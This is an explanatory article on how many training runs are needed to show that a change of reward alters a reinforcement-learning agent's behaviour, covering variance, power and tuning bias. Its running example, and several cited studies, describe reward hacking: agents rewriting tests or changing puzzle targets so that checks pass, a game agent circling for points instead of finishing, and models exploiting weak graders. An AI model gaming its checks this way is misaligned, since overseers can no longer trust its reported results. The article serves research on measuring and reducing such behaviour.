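# How many training runs are needed to show that a reward design changes an agent's behaviour

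## What is compared when a reward is changed

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by scoring what it does. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the environment is the system the agent interacts with, the policy is the mapping from states to actions that makes up the agent's behaviour, and the reward signal defines the goal. The training algorithm repeats this cycle many times and adjusts the policy so that well-rewarded actions become more frequent. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) formally defines the algorithm's target as the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. The agent can be a robot controller or a game player. In much current work it is a language model that can already write text and code and is trained further with reinforcement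 learning.

Developers who dislike what an agent does often change the reward. For example, they might add a penalty for cheating, train a new agent, and find that it cheats less than the old one. The penalty may have caused the difference, but so may variation between training runs, because two agents trained with the same reward also behave differently, sometimes by just as much. The number of agents developers must train to tell these explanations apart depends on how much agents trained with the same reward vary and on what they want to claim about the penalty.

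### What a reward design contains

The example used throughout comes from *Countdown-Code*, in which Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained language models on an arithmetic puzzle: combine some given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The agent works on two files, one with the puzzle and a blank for the answer, and the other with a test that checks the answer. Reward A is 1 if the test passes and 0 otherwise, ignoring a small reward for correct formatting. Since the agent may edit both files, it can earn the 1 by solving the puzzle, altering the target or rewriting the test so that everything passes. Altering the target or rewriting the test is reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designer did not intend. Khalifa and colleagues also tried a reward with a penalty *p* for cheating, which gives 1 for a real solution, 1 − *p* for a cheat and 0 for a failed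 test, with *p* set to 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. Reward B is the version with *p* = 0.50. The runs trained with reward A form one arm of the comparison, and those trained with reward B form the other.

A reward design includes the reward's terms, their weights, and whatever does the grading. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, gave coding agents 0.5 for a program that compiles and 3 for one that passes the tests. *When and What to Ask* (2026), on training models to ask clarifying questions, uses a hand-set penalty of −2.0 for answering too early. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the reward mixes scores from a language-model judge with a rule-based check in the ratio 9 to 1. Replacing the judge changes the reward design, even if every written criterion stays the same. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of changing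 the grader on medical and science questions. In each subject, they trained one model with a weak grader and one with a strong grader, and kept the checklists and all other settings fixed.

The size of a change to a reward function is a poor guide to its effect. *STARC* (2023) points out that two reward functions can be far apart numerically and still rank all policies in the same order, or be close together and rank them in opposite orders. There are mathematical methods for comparing rewards without training anything. These are useful for checking whether a reward captures what the designer meant because, as *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) explains, judging a reward by the agents it produces mixes up faults of the reward with faults of the training algorithm. But an experiment on how agents will behave should include the algorithm, since it is part of the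 cause. The findings then apply to a reward together with a particular algorithm, starting model and length of training, and may not carry over to others.

### Where chance enters a training run

A training run is one complete training of an agent from a stated starting point. Much of what happens in it is random. A network trained from scratch begins with random weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. A language model usually begins from a saved copy, whose weights are already set, but many developers train small add-on layers instead of the whole model, and these layers can start with random values. In an experiment in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026), which used imitation of worked examples rather than rewards, the random choices were the initial values of such layers and the order of the training data. In the reinforcement-learning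 runs of *MLToolBench* (2026), which all started from one saved model, the random choices were the order of the tasks and the sampling of the agent's actions. A language model can respond differently to the same prompt because the software draws each word from a set of probabilities. The environment may also add randomness, through shuffled cards or simulated users.

Software produces all these choices from a starting number, the seed, and "three seeds" is shorthand for three runs. Two runs with the same seed can still differ. Computers round the results of additions, so a total can depend slightly on the order in which the numbers are summed, and graphics processors do not always sum in the same order. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) mentions some remaining variation of this kind between reinforcement-learning runs with identical seeds. According to *Reproducibility is the New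 Copyleft* (2026), careful settings can make training repeatable on one platform, though generally not bit for bit across different processors or software versions. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing even a single bit in the initial weights leads to a vastly different final model.

Reinforcement learning also magnifies small accidents in another way, because the agent's own actions supply its training data. Suppose the puzzle-solving agent initially rewrites the test in one attempt out of a thousand. In one run, such an attempt happens to occur early. It earns full reward, so the algorithm makes it more likely, and cheating soon takes over. In another run, the first cheat comes late, when the agent already solves most puzzles honestly and a cheat earns little more than its usual attempts. Deng and colleagues collected 325 runs on coding tasks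 and recorded the step at which at least half of an agent's attempts were hacks. Repeated runs of one recipe reached that point at different times, so the researchers set out to predict a distribution of onset times for each recipe rather than a single time. Having more attempts per task could make the onset earlier, which fits the idea that the lucky discovery of a cheat matters.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, treat the performance of a training method as a random variable and the result of each run as one draw from its distribution. Any other behaviour can be treated the same way. A developer who fixes the seed may be able to reproduce a run exactly, but that run may still be unusual. Kirouane and Petrocheilos compare repeating a run to measuring an object twice to learn the precision of the ruler.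 They repeated a run only after spending weeks interpreting differences that turned out to be smaller than the gap between two runs of the same recipe.

### A yardstick outside the rewards

Training software reports the reward at every step, but reward totals can't be used to compare the arms' behaviour because they also depend on the scoring. In the puzzle example, suppose an agent solves 30% of its puzzles, cheats on 60% and fails the remaining 10%. It averages 0.90 under reward A and 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.60 under reward B. Its behaviour is the same in both cases, so the drop of 0.30 comes entirely from the scoring. An agent that solves 60% of the puzzles and never cheats also averages 0.60 under reward B, the same as the agent that cheats on 60%.

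Rewards also don't share a unit. The largest possible reward is 1 in the puzzle example and 3.5 in the design of Deng and colleagues. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) treats rewards as equivalent if they differ only in scale, in a constant shift, or in a type of intermediate reward called "potential-based shaping". These differences change the totals but not which behaviour is best. Other intermediate rewards, though meant to help learning, can change which behaviour is best. DeepMind (2020) showed this with an example from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which an agent was trained on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets over and over, and it scored on average 20% above human players without finishing the race.

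A comparison of rewards therefore needs an outcome measure, a score for behaviour that the researcher applies in the same way to every arm and that is separate from the rewards being compared. For the puzzles, a natural measure is the share of new puzzles on which a wrong answer passes the test. Khalifa and colleagues could compute this exactly by checking each answer against the original puzzle, and in their main experiments they kept this check out of training. The separation is weaker in the arms with a penalty, because the penalty depends on detecting the cheat. This does little harm if detection is perfect, but otherwise an agent may learn the cheats that the detector misses, and a measure based on the same detector will show an improvement. A second measure from a different source helps. Khalifa and colleagues also tested their agents on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems,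 with another language model as the judge of cheating. On these problems, the rate of hacking among solutions that passed the visible tests fell from 38% to 15% as the penalty grew.

A study that uses only one outcome measure can report a clear result that another measure would contradict. Mahmoud and colleagues scored their models' answers with a panel of three stronger language models. For the models trained with the weak grader, the grader's own score rose steeply while the panel's score levelled off. The panel's preferences also depended on how it judged. It compared the medical model trained with the strong grader to the untrained model. With the checklist, it preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but when it judged overall quality without the checklist, it preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. The checklists mostly rewarded the presence of content, and training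 had made the answers longer and less accurate.

### Three claims that need different evidence

The claim "this trained agent cheats on 30% of puzzles" is about one agent, so more training runs don't help to check it. Checking it takes many episodes, where an episode is a single test of the finished agent. With 1,000 new puzzles, the margin of error on a 30% rate is about plus or minus 3 percentage points.

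"Reward B yields agents that cheat less, on average" is a claim about a way of making agents. Testing one agent from each arm on 1,000 puzzles shows precisely how those two agents differ, but gives little evidence about that claim. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) draw this distinction between an artifact and the procedure that created it. To let others study the procedure, they trained the language model BERT 25 times, varying only the initial weights and the order of the data.

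Published results often mix averages over repeated trainings with results from single models. A chart in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), on reward hacking by models trained to have a certain character, shows bars that average over repeated trainings, with a dot for each training, next to single models with 95% intervals. For a single model, such an interval can reflect only the choice of test tasks. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own work. They could do only one run per configuration, and their intervals leave out the randomness of training. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) shows how misleading a single run can be. It trained an assistant to decide when to speak up in a group conversation, using two rewards with three runs each, and measured how far the assistant's decisions depended on its written reasoning. Every run gave a statistically significant effect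 on its own test items, but for one of the rewards the effect was positive in two runs and negative in the third.

An average cannot support the separate claim that reward B rarely or never produces a bad agent. Suppose ten agents each cheat on 5% of puzzles, while in another group of ten, nine never cheat and one cheats on half. The averages are equal, but a developer who releases one agent from the second group has a one in ten chance of releasing one that cheats on half the puzzles. The first group carries no such risk. Kirouane and Petrocheilos may have seen a milder case. Two of their three identical runs scored almost the same and the other scored well below, which looked to them more like an occasional failure than even scatter. A claim about rare failures requires enough runs to see the bad end of the distribution, which is usually far more than a claim about the average requires.

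### The statistical terms in one example

Suppose a researcher trains four agents with each of two rewards and tests all eight on the same large set of new puzzles. The invented figures below show the percentage of puzzles on which each agent cheats.

| Arm | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A (no penalty) | 18 | 26 | 34 | 42 | 30 | 10.3 |
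| Reward B (penalty 0.50) | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 20 | 10.3 |

The standard deviation measures how far a typical run lies from the mean of its arm, here about 10 points. The difference between the means is also 10 points, and dividing it by the standard deviation gives the effect size, about 1. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) instead uses "effect size" for the undivided difference. The divided version is more useful for planning, because a 10-point difference is easy to see if runs within an arm typically vary by 2 points and hard to see if they vary by 30.

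The eight runs are only a sample. If the true means differ by one standard deviation and the results of individual runs are normally distributed around them, comparing one run from each arm will rank the rewards in the wrong order about one time in four. Comparing the averages of three runs from each arm will still do so about one time in nine.

A study can produce a false positive, which is finding a difference that doesn't exist, or a false negative, which is missing one that does. In their 2018 tutorial, Colas and colleagues compared two algorithms with the same true performance, using five runs each, and the usual test found a significant difference. The significance level is the accepted chance of a false positive, usually 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. With four runs per arm and a true effect size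 of 1, power is only about 22%, so a study like the one in the table would miss the effect nearly four times out of five.

A 95% confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the true difference, computed so that 95% of such ranges would contain it if the study were repeated many times. For the data in the table, the interval runs from about 8 points in favour of reward A to about 28 points in favour of reward B. Because the interval includes zero, the researcher cannot conclude at the 5% level that the rewards differ. She also cannot conclude that there is no difference, because the eight runs are compatible both with a penalty that removes nearly all the cheating and with one that makes it somewhat worse.

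## Setting up the comparison and choosing what to repeat

Each of the eight agents in the example was tested on many puzzles, yet the confidence interval was too wide to show which reward was better. More puzzles would have narrowed it very little, because most of the uncertainty came from having so few agents. Anyone planning such a comparison has to decide how many agents to train, how long to test each one, which stages of training to repeat, and what to keep the same when the reward changes.

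### Why the run is the unit to count

If a researcher tests one agent from each arm on 1,000 puzzles, a standard significance test will treat the 2,000 results as independent. For a claim about the rewards, this is an error, because any accident in an agent's training affects all 1,000 of its results. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineering and computer science, calls the error pseudoreplication. In its example, a million data packets from one run of a simulated wireless network, with one seed and one layout, still count as one replication. The guide recommends reducing each run to a single number, such as the share of puzzles on which the agent cheated, and computing all statistics from those numbers.

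*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) compares an agent to a laboratory rat and a fully specified training method to a subspecies. Timing one rat in a maze a thousand times would reveal little about how fast the subspecies learns.

Testing both agents on the same items removes the noise from some items being harder than others, but not the variation from training. *Outcome-Routed Distillation and Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared models this way and also trained one recipe a second time, changing only the seed. On a test of using software tools, the two runs of that recipe differed by 1.6 to 1.9 points, while two of the recipes being compared differed by 0.16.

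### The variance of an arm's average

Let *y* be the result of one episode, 1 if the agent misbehaves and 0 if it doesn't. For episode *j* of run *i*,

*y*ᵢⱼ = μ + *a*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here μ is the true average rate of the arm, *a*ᵢ is the distance of run *i*'s true rate from that average, and *e*ᵢⱼ is the luck of the single episode. Write σ²_run for the variance of *a* and σ²_ep for the variance of *e*. Averaging *m* episodes from one run divides the episode variance by *m* but leaves *a*ᵢ as it was, because it is the same in every episode of that run. The score of one run therefore has variance σ²_run + σ²_ep/*m*. Separate runs are independent, so averaging *N* of them divides both parts by *N*:

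Variance of the arm's average = σ²_run / *N* + σ²_ep / (*N* × *m*)

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one. The number of episodes appears only in the second term.

Suppose the average misbehaviour rate is 10% and the between-run standard deviation is 5 percentage points, so typical agents misbehave in 5% to 15% of episodes. Then σ²_run is 0.05² = 0.0025. For a yes-or-no outcome, σ²_ep is roughly the rate times one minus the rate, here 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09.

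| Runs | Episodes per run | Run term | Episode term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 500 | 0.000833 | 0.000060 | 3.0 points |
| 3 | 5,000 | 0.000833 | 0.000006 | 2.9 points |
| 6 | 500 | 0.000417 | 0.000030 | 2.1 points |

Doubling the number of runs lowers the standard error by 0.9 points, compared with 0.1 points for using ten times as many test episodes. Even with unlimited test episodes, the standard error for three runs can't fall below 5/√3, or 2.9 points.

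A researcher who treats the 1,500 episodes in the first row as independent will calculate a standard error of 0.8 points, about a quarter of the true one. If she then compares two arms whose rewards have the same effect, she will find a "significant" difference about 60% of the time instead of 5%. With 5,000 episodes per run, this rises to about 87%, because the extra episodes shrink the standard error she calculates but barely change the true one. The 1,500 episodes give about as much information about the reward as a single episode from each of 100 separately trained agents.

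The standard deviation in the formula has to be the one across independent runs of the same configuration, or the answer is meaningless. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training language models, warns against using the spread of scores across prompts or the variation in a score from one training step to the next. The measured spread across runs is still slightly too large, because each run's score includes some episode noise. If scores based on 500 episodes have a standard deviation of 5.2 points, subtracting the episode variance (0.0027 − 0.00018) leaves a between-run standard deviation of 5.0 points. With 50 episodes per run, the same agents would show a spread of about 6.6 points. The spread across the repeated fine-tunes in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), each scored on 200 to 245 samples, also combines between-run variation with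 sampling noise.

The choice of test tasks adds another source of variation. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) measured it by comparing small agents with and without a memory on a task where they had to find and pick up a red ball on a grid. The study used 30 seeds for each kind of agent and retested every trained agent three times. Differences in difficulty between the maps were the largest source of variation. These differences cancel when both kinds of agent are tested on the same 64 maps, because a hard map is hard for both, but they add uncertainty if the claim is about maps in general. Estimating the gap between the agents to within 5 points would take 21 seeds if the claim covers only those 64 maps and 178 if it covers new ones. For new maps, testing on more maps would take much less compute than training more seeds.

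So both arms should face the same tasks, and the tasks should be many and varied. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) proves a related result for coding tests. If every trial takes the same resources and the total number is fixed, using a new variant of the task each time gives the most precise estimate of an agent's average performance. For the puzzle-solving agent, 500 episodes should be 500 different puzzles rather than 50 puzzles tried ten times each.

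### Dividing a budget between runs and episodes

New runs usually cost far more than new episodes, so some testing of each run is worth paying for. Let training one agent cost *T* and testing it on one episode cost *c*. An arm with *N* runs then costs *N*(*T* + *cm*). Multiplying this cost by the variance of the average removes *N*:

(σ²_run + σ²_ep/*m*) × (*T* + *cm*)

When this product is multiplied out, only two of its terms depend on *m*. One is σ²_run × *cm*, which grows with more testing, and the other is σ²_ep × *T*/*m*, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the best number of episodes per run:

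*m* = √( (*T*/*c*) × (σ²_ep/σ²_run) )

The rest of the money goes on as many runs as it will buy.

Suppose training a run costs $100, a test episode costs one cent, and the budget is $1,060 per arm. With the variances from the example, *m* is √(10,000 × 36) = 600 episodes per run. Each run then costs $106 including its test, so the budget covers ten runs per arm.

| Runs | Episodes per run | Total cost | Standard error |
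|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 600 | $1,060 | 1.6 points |
| 8 | 3,250 | $1,060 | 1.8 points |
| 6 | about 7,670 | $1,060 | 2.0 points |
| 3 | about 25,330 | $1,060 | 2.9 points |

Halving or doubling the 600 episodes raises the variance by less than 3% for the same money, so rough estimates of the costs and variances are good enough. The between-run variance is usually the least certain of these estimates. Kirouane and Petrocheilos recommend repeating a run before trying any variations, and their own check took one additional training run.

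Too little testing can also waste a training budget. Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, trained simulated human arms to point, press buttons and follow targets under many different rewards. Each training run took 12 to 72 hours, but they tested each finished button-pressing agent on only five episodes of ten trials. If an agent truly succeeds 90% of the time, a score from 50 independent trials has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. More trials, at no more than four seconds of simulated time each, would have taken very little time compared with the training.

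Reveron-Fonseca calculated that testing every agent three times instead of once would reduce the seeds needed to detect a 5-point gap in final success only from 43 to 36. Repeated tests help more when episode noise causes most of the variation in the outcome measure. The study also recorded whether each agent had "acquired" the task, meaning that its score passed a threshold at two tests in a row, and about 76% of the variation in this yes-or-no verdict was episode noise. Three tests cut the seeds needed to detect a 10-point gap in the acquisition rate from 93 to 46. Detecting a 10-point gap in the success rate itself takes only 11 seeds with a single test.

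Physical robots are another exception, because each episode takes a person's time. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tested robot-arm controllers in blocks of ten object placements. If a controller's true success rate is 65%, the rate measured on one block has a standard error of 15 percentage points. For one kind of controller, two seeds succeeded in 98 of 150 and 32 of 50 trials, and the researchers found no detectable difference. But the standard error of that difference is about 8 points, so the test could miss a true difference of 10 points.

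### Six runs of Why2Speak

Mendi and Bent directly compared two rewards in an experiment on when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation, and they reported the results of every run. The agent, an openly available language model called Qwen3-8B, read the beginning of a conversation, reasoned in writing, and then chose to speak or stay silent. Speaking was the right choice at about 13% of the decision points.

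The first reward gave 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. The second added a bonus of 0.3 to a correct decision if it depended on the agent's reasoning. To check this, the training software compared the decision after the complete reasoning with the decision after only part of it, and counted the decision as dependent if the two differed. Runs with either reward started from the same saved model and used the same algorithm and settings for 150 iterations. Each run took two to three hours.

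Mendi and Bent needed a stricter outcome measure than the check inside the reward, because cutting the reasoning short can change a decision merely by disturbing the format the model is used to. They therefore tested the finished agents once with only the first half of the reasoning and once with neutral filler text of the same length instead. The "dependence gap" is the share of decisions that changed with filler minus the share that changed with half the reasoning. In the untrained model these shares were 0.403 and 0.277, a gap of +0.126. A positive gap means that the content of the first half made the model more likely to keep its original decision.

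| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 | +0.029 | 0.091 |
| Bonus for depending on reasoning | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 | +0.084 | 0.024 |

In an item-by-item comparison, all six gaps differ significantly from zero, including the one with the opposite sign. The least significant gap has a p-value of 0.020, which means that chance in the test items would produce a gap at least that large only 2% of the time. A team that trained only one run per arm would have obtained one of nine possible pairs. The bonus appears to increase dependence on reasoning in six of those pairs, by as much as 0.18, to reduce it in two, and to make no difference in one.

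The p-values imply that the test items contribute a standard error of about 0.02 to each gap, while the standard deviation between the three accuracy runs is 0.091. The items therefore account for about a twentieth of the variance between those runs, so a much larger test set would have barely reduced the spread.

When each run counts as one observation, the means differ by 0.056 with a standard error of 0.054, which is no evidence of an effect. Reliably detecting a true difference of this size would take more than twenty runs per arm. Mendi and Bent concluded that the bonus brought no measurable improvement, and that researchers should compare rewards across runs. Three runs per arm are also compatible with a sizeable benefit, so the results don't show that the bonus is useless. The runs with the bonus lie closer together, but this is weak evidence that it makes training more consistent.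 If results in both arms were normally distributed with equal variance, three runs each would give sample variances this far apart about one time in eight.

### Which stage of training to repeat

A language-model agent goes through several rounds of training. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, fine-tuning on worked examples turns it into an assistant, and reinforcement learning comes after that. If a trained model does the grading, its own training adds another round. Each round involves chance, and a researcher who repeats only the last one samples only the chance in that round. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021) divides a model's expected error into the error of the average prediction and three variances, which come from pretraining, fine-tuning and the choice of checkpoint (the saved copy of the model). In *Identically Trained Language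 Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested 150 small models on disguised harmful requests. The pretraining run accounted for 32% of the variation in how often the models complied, the seed of the later training for 19%, and the choice of pretraining data for the rest.

"Three seeds" can mean different things. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, a new seed changed the initial weights of two controllers but not of the other two, which started from pretrained models.

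The starting checkpoint can also change how much the later runs vary. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to copies of one model saved at different points of its pretraining. Two runs with different seeds, both starting from a copy trained on 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), had nearly identical training reward curves, but one improved substantially on a test of school mathematics and the other barely improved. The problem affected copies saved before about 10 billion tokens. A between-run standard deviation measured from one checkpoint may therefore be wrong for another, and the training reward may not show this.

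Studies commonly repeat only the training stage that takes the least compute. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), the researchers gave models extra training on invented documents about a charter for AI dispatch clerks, then fine-tuned them on examples of the clerk's work. They tested whether the models followed the charter when it conflicted with the cheapest option. Most results are based on 3,000 decisions by a single trained model. In one experiment, they repeated the fine-tuning but not the earlier training on documents.

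Their control models suggest what this leaves out. Four versions of one mid-sized model, trained on between 1 and 50 million tokens of ordinary text instead of charter documents, followed the charter in 21%, 29%, 18% and 22% of the decisions. With 3,000 decisions, the margin of error is about 1.5 points. The amount of text may explain some of the 11-point range, though there is no steady trend. The main effect is far larger than this range, since training on 50 million tokens with charter documents raised the rate to 65%. Claiming a 5-point effect in the same setting would require repeated runs of both stages.

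Starting both arms from the same checkpoint is good practice because anything that affects them equally cancels when they are compared. But the new reward may still work better from some checkpoints than from others. Suppose the true effect of a penalty has a standard deviation of 4 points across checkpoints, and runs from the same checkpoint have a standard deviation of 5. With ten runs per arm, all from one checkpoint, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 25/10) = 2.2 points if the claim is about that checkpoint. If the claim is about models of this kind in general, the standard error must also include the variance across checkpoints, which raises it to √(5 + 16) = 4.6 points. More runs from the same checkpoint can never bring it below 4. Using five checkpoints, with two runs per arm from each, lowers it to √(5 + 16/5) = 2.9 points for the same number of runs, but requires five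 separately pretrained models.

A company choosing a reward for its one base model needs only the first kind of claim, so it can keep the checkpoint fixed and repeat only the reinforcement learning. A paper that recommends a reward to other developers makes the second kind.

The same reasoning applies to the grader. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) studied 25 reward models, which are trained to score other models' outputs. All 25 performed about equally well on familiar data, but those from the same pretraining run agreed with each other more and tended to overrate the same outputs. To show that a reward works with graders of a certain type, a researcher should therefore vary the grader's pretraining as well as its fine-tuning. If the claim is about one particular grader, that grader is part of the reward design and should stay the same in every run.

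### What to hold equal between the arms

The arms should differ in reward design but match in everything else that affects behaviour, including starting checkpoints, training tasks, reward scale, training length, the rule for choosing the final model, and tuning effort.

Using the same list of seeds in both arms also helps, but a single seed for the whole program may not keep the arms matched. If one arm draws more random numbers than the other, all later random choices can differ between the arms, including the order of the tasks. An earlier version of the guide by Patterson and colleagues, *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), recommends separate random-number generators for the agent and the environment, so that the environment can present the same starting situations to both arms even if the agents behave differently.

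Reward scale matters because in the simplest algorithms the size of each update is proportional to the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten then works like multiplying the learning rate (the step size of training) by ten. Many algorithms rescale the rewards to prevent this, and both arms should use the same rescaling. Even then, one arm may get more usable feedback than the other. The algorithm in *Why2Speak* compares a group of attempts at the same prompt, and it learns nothing from a group in which every attempt earns the same reward. With the accuracy reward, this happened in about 15 of 16 groups. A bonus can create differences within a group of correct answers, which gives the algorithm more to learn from in the same number of steps. Mendi and Bent trained another agent with settings that reduced the share of groups with identical rewards to about 3 in 16. Its decisions were no better,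 which makes it less likely that a shortage of usable feedback explains their result.

Runs being compared are usually given the same number of training steps, but that number has to suit the claim. Selder and colleagues found that very large bonuses for completing a task could slow down learning. A comparison that stops early would then measure how fast the agent learns under each reward rather than how it finally behaves. According to Patterson and colleagues, shortening the experiments on a standard set of Atari games dramatically changes the ranking of algorithms. Stopping early is riskier still with reward hacking, which can start suddenly and at different times in identical runs. If a penalty only delays the hacking, a study that stops at step 500 may find a large benefit that is gone by step 1,000. Measuring behaviour at several fixed points in every run would reveal this.

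Training software usually saves many checkpoints during a run, and their scores fluctuate. Picking the checkpoint with the least cheating in one arm and the last checkpoint in the other favours the first arm even if the rewards are equivalent. The researcher should fix a rule before training, such as "the last checkpoint" or "the one that solves the most validation puzzles", and apply it to every run. She then needs a separate set of puzzles for the final score. Reveron-Fonseca chose checkpoints by their scores on one set of maps and measured the result on a held-out set that no run had seen. The main conclusions were the same with end-of-training checkpoints on another set of maps, so they did not depend on the rule.

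The arms of a comparison should also run on matching computers. In *Outcome-Routed Distillation and Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models*, the same untrained model scored between 65.62 and 67.76 on different machines. This 2.14-point range was larger than the effects under study, so the researchers trained and scored all arms of a comparison on one class of processor.

### How unequal tuning produces a false effect

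Before a serious comparison, researchers usually try several learning rates and other settings. They tend to do more of this tuning for the new reward than for the old one, which can itself create a difference in behaviour.

The first is luck. Suppose the cheating rate averages 10% under both rewards at every setting. The researcher trains three runs with the old reward at its usual setting. For the new reward, she tries ten settings with three runs each and reports the one with the least cheating. Each three-run average has a standard error of 3.0 points, as in the earlier example, and the lowest of ten such averages is typically about 4.6 points below the true rate. The new reward therefore appears to reduce cheating from 10% to 5.4%. Patterson and colleagues call this maximization bias. At a minimum, they recommend choosing the setting first, then training it again with fresh seeds and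 reporting only the new runs. In the example, the average of the fresh runs would return to about 10%.

Tuning only one arm can also create a difference that persists with new seeds. Suppose a high learning rate leads to 20% cheating and a low one to 10%, whichever reward is used. The researcher trains with the old reward at the default high rate, but tunes the learning rate for the new reward and settles on the low one. The arms now differ by 10 points. More runs will narrow the confidence interval around this difference, which is real but caused by the learning rate rather than the reward.

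Patterson and colleagues compared a supposedly new algorithm with DQN, a well-known one, on a game about landing a spacecraft. The supposedly new algorithm looked much better than a freely available version of DQN with default settings. Once they had tuned DQN for the game, its performance improved greatly and the other algorithm's advantage disappeared. Using the same settings for every agent doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Reveron-Fonseca tried three learning rates on two types of agent. The default rate was best for one, but the other scored 0.42 at its best rate and no more than 0.31 at the default.

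The search procedure should therefore be the same for each arm, with the same number of settings, the same number of runs per setting and the same criterion for choosing between settings. Total reward cannot be that criterion if the rewards are on different scales, but the share of puzzles honestly solved could be. Reveron-Fonseca wrote the selection rule into a plan beforehand and used three tuning seeds that were excluded from the final results. If the new reward has an adjustable penalty, trying different penalties also counts as tuning, so six learning rates for the old reward would match three learning rates combined with each of two penalties for the new one.

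Searches also have to be large enough to give a stable ranking. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that a search often turns up good settings for each algorithm long before the ranking of the algorithms becomes stable. It recommends 25 to 50 trials per algorithm and dataset as a compromise, and warns that additional seeds can't make up for too small a search. Few teams that train large language models can run so many trials, but they can at least run as many for the old reward as for the new one, and report the number.

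## How much identical training runs differ

Matching the arms and tuning them equally removes systematic differences between them, but chance differences remain. Henderson, Islam and colleagues showed early on how large these can be in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017). They trained a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and compared the groups as if they were two algorithms. The average learning curves were far apart, and a t-test, the usual test for a difference between two averages, gave p = 0.0016.

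The exact p-value deserves little weight, because the test averaged over the whole course of training and all the points on a learning curve come from the same few runs. The spread of the final scores is easier to interpret. Henderson and colleagues also ran PPO, a widely used algorithm, five times on each of several robots. The standard deviation of the final scores was about 5% of the average on a hopping robot and about 33% on HalfCheetah. A spread measured on one task can therefore be a badly wrong estimate for another, even with the same algorithm and network.

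### Measurements from language models

Most measurements for language models use three runs, because each run takes so much computing. One large run in *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) took 256 graphics processors about 44 hours. The researchers trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights ("7B" and "32B") to write programs, using rewards that differed in how strictly they tested each program. The loosest rewards accepted a program that passed the tests with short inputs, even if it would be far too slow on long ones, while the strictest required it to pass every test.

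*MLToolBench* also compared rewards, training agents to do machine-learning engineering either with a reward for the final result alone or with an additional score for each tool use. *PARETORSI-GYM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used fine-tuning on worked examples, which AI agents chose over five rounds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also fine-tuned on worked examples, to make a 35B model reason in Greek, and Chang and colleagues trained 150 small models to refuse harmful requests.

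| Study | Model and training | What varied | Runs | Measure | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 32B, reinforcement learning | Seed | 3 per reward | Problems solved | 0.2–0.5 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 7B, reinforcement learning | Seed | 3 per reward | Problems solved | 0.7–1.0 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 32B, reinforcement learning | Seed | 3 per reward | Hard problems: program too slow or memory-hungry | 0.9–1.3 |
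| Zheng and colleagues | 32B, reinforcement learning | Seed | 3 per reward | Hard problems: wrong answer or crash | 0.7–3.3 |
| *MLToolBench* | 35B, reinforcement learning | Task order, sampled actions | 3 per reward | Success on familiar and unfamiliar tasks | 0.6–1.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | 4B, fine-tuning | Seed, and probably the chosen data | 3 per agent | Accuracy in five subjects | 0.7–6.9 |
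| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | 35B, fine-tuning | Initial values of added layers, data order | 3 | Accuracy on Greek reasoning tasks | 4.4 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | 35B, fine-tuning | Initial values of added layers, data order | 3 | Answers without the requested final line | 20 |
| Chang and colleagues | 1B, pretraining and safety training | Seeds of both stages | 6 per dataset, 25 datasets | Harmful prompts answered | 3.4 |

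A standard deviation from three runs is very uncertain. If the results follow a bell curve, its 95% interval extends from about half the measured value to more than six times it. For Kirouane and Petrocheilos's standard deviation of 4.4 points, the interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points. The figure from Chang and colleagues is the least uncertain in the table because it pools 25 groups of models.

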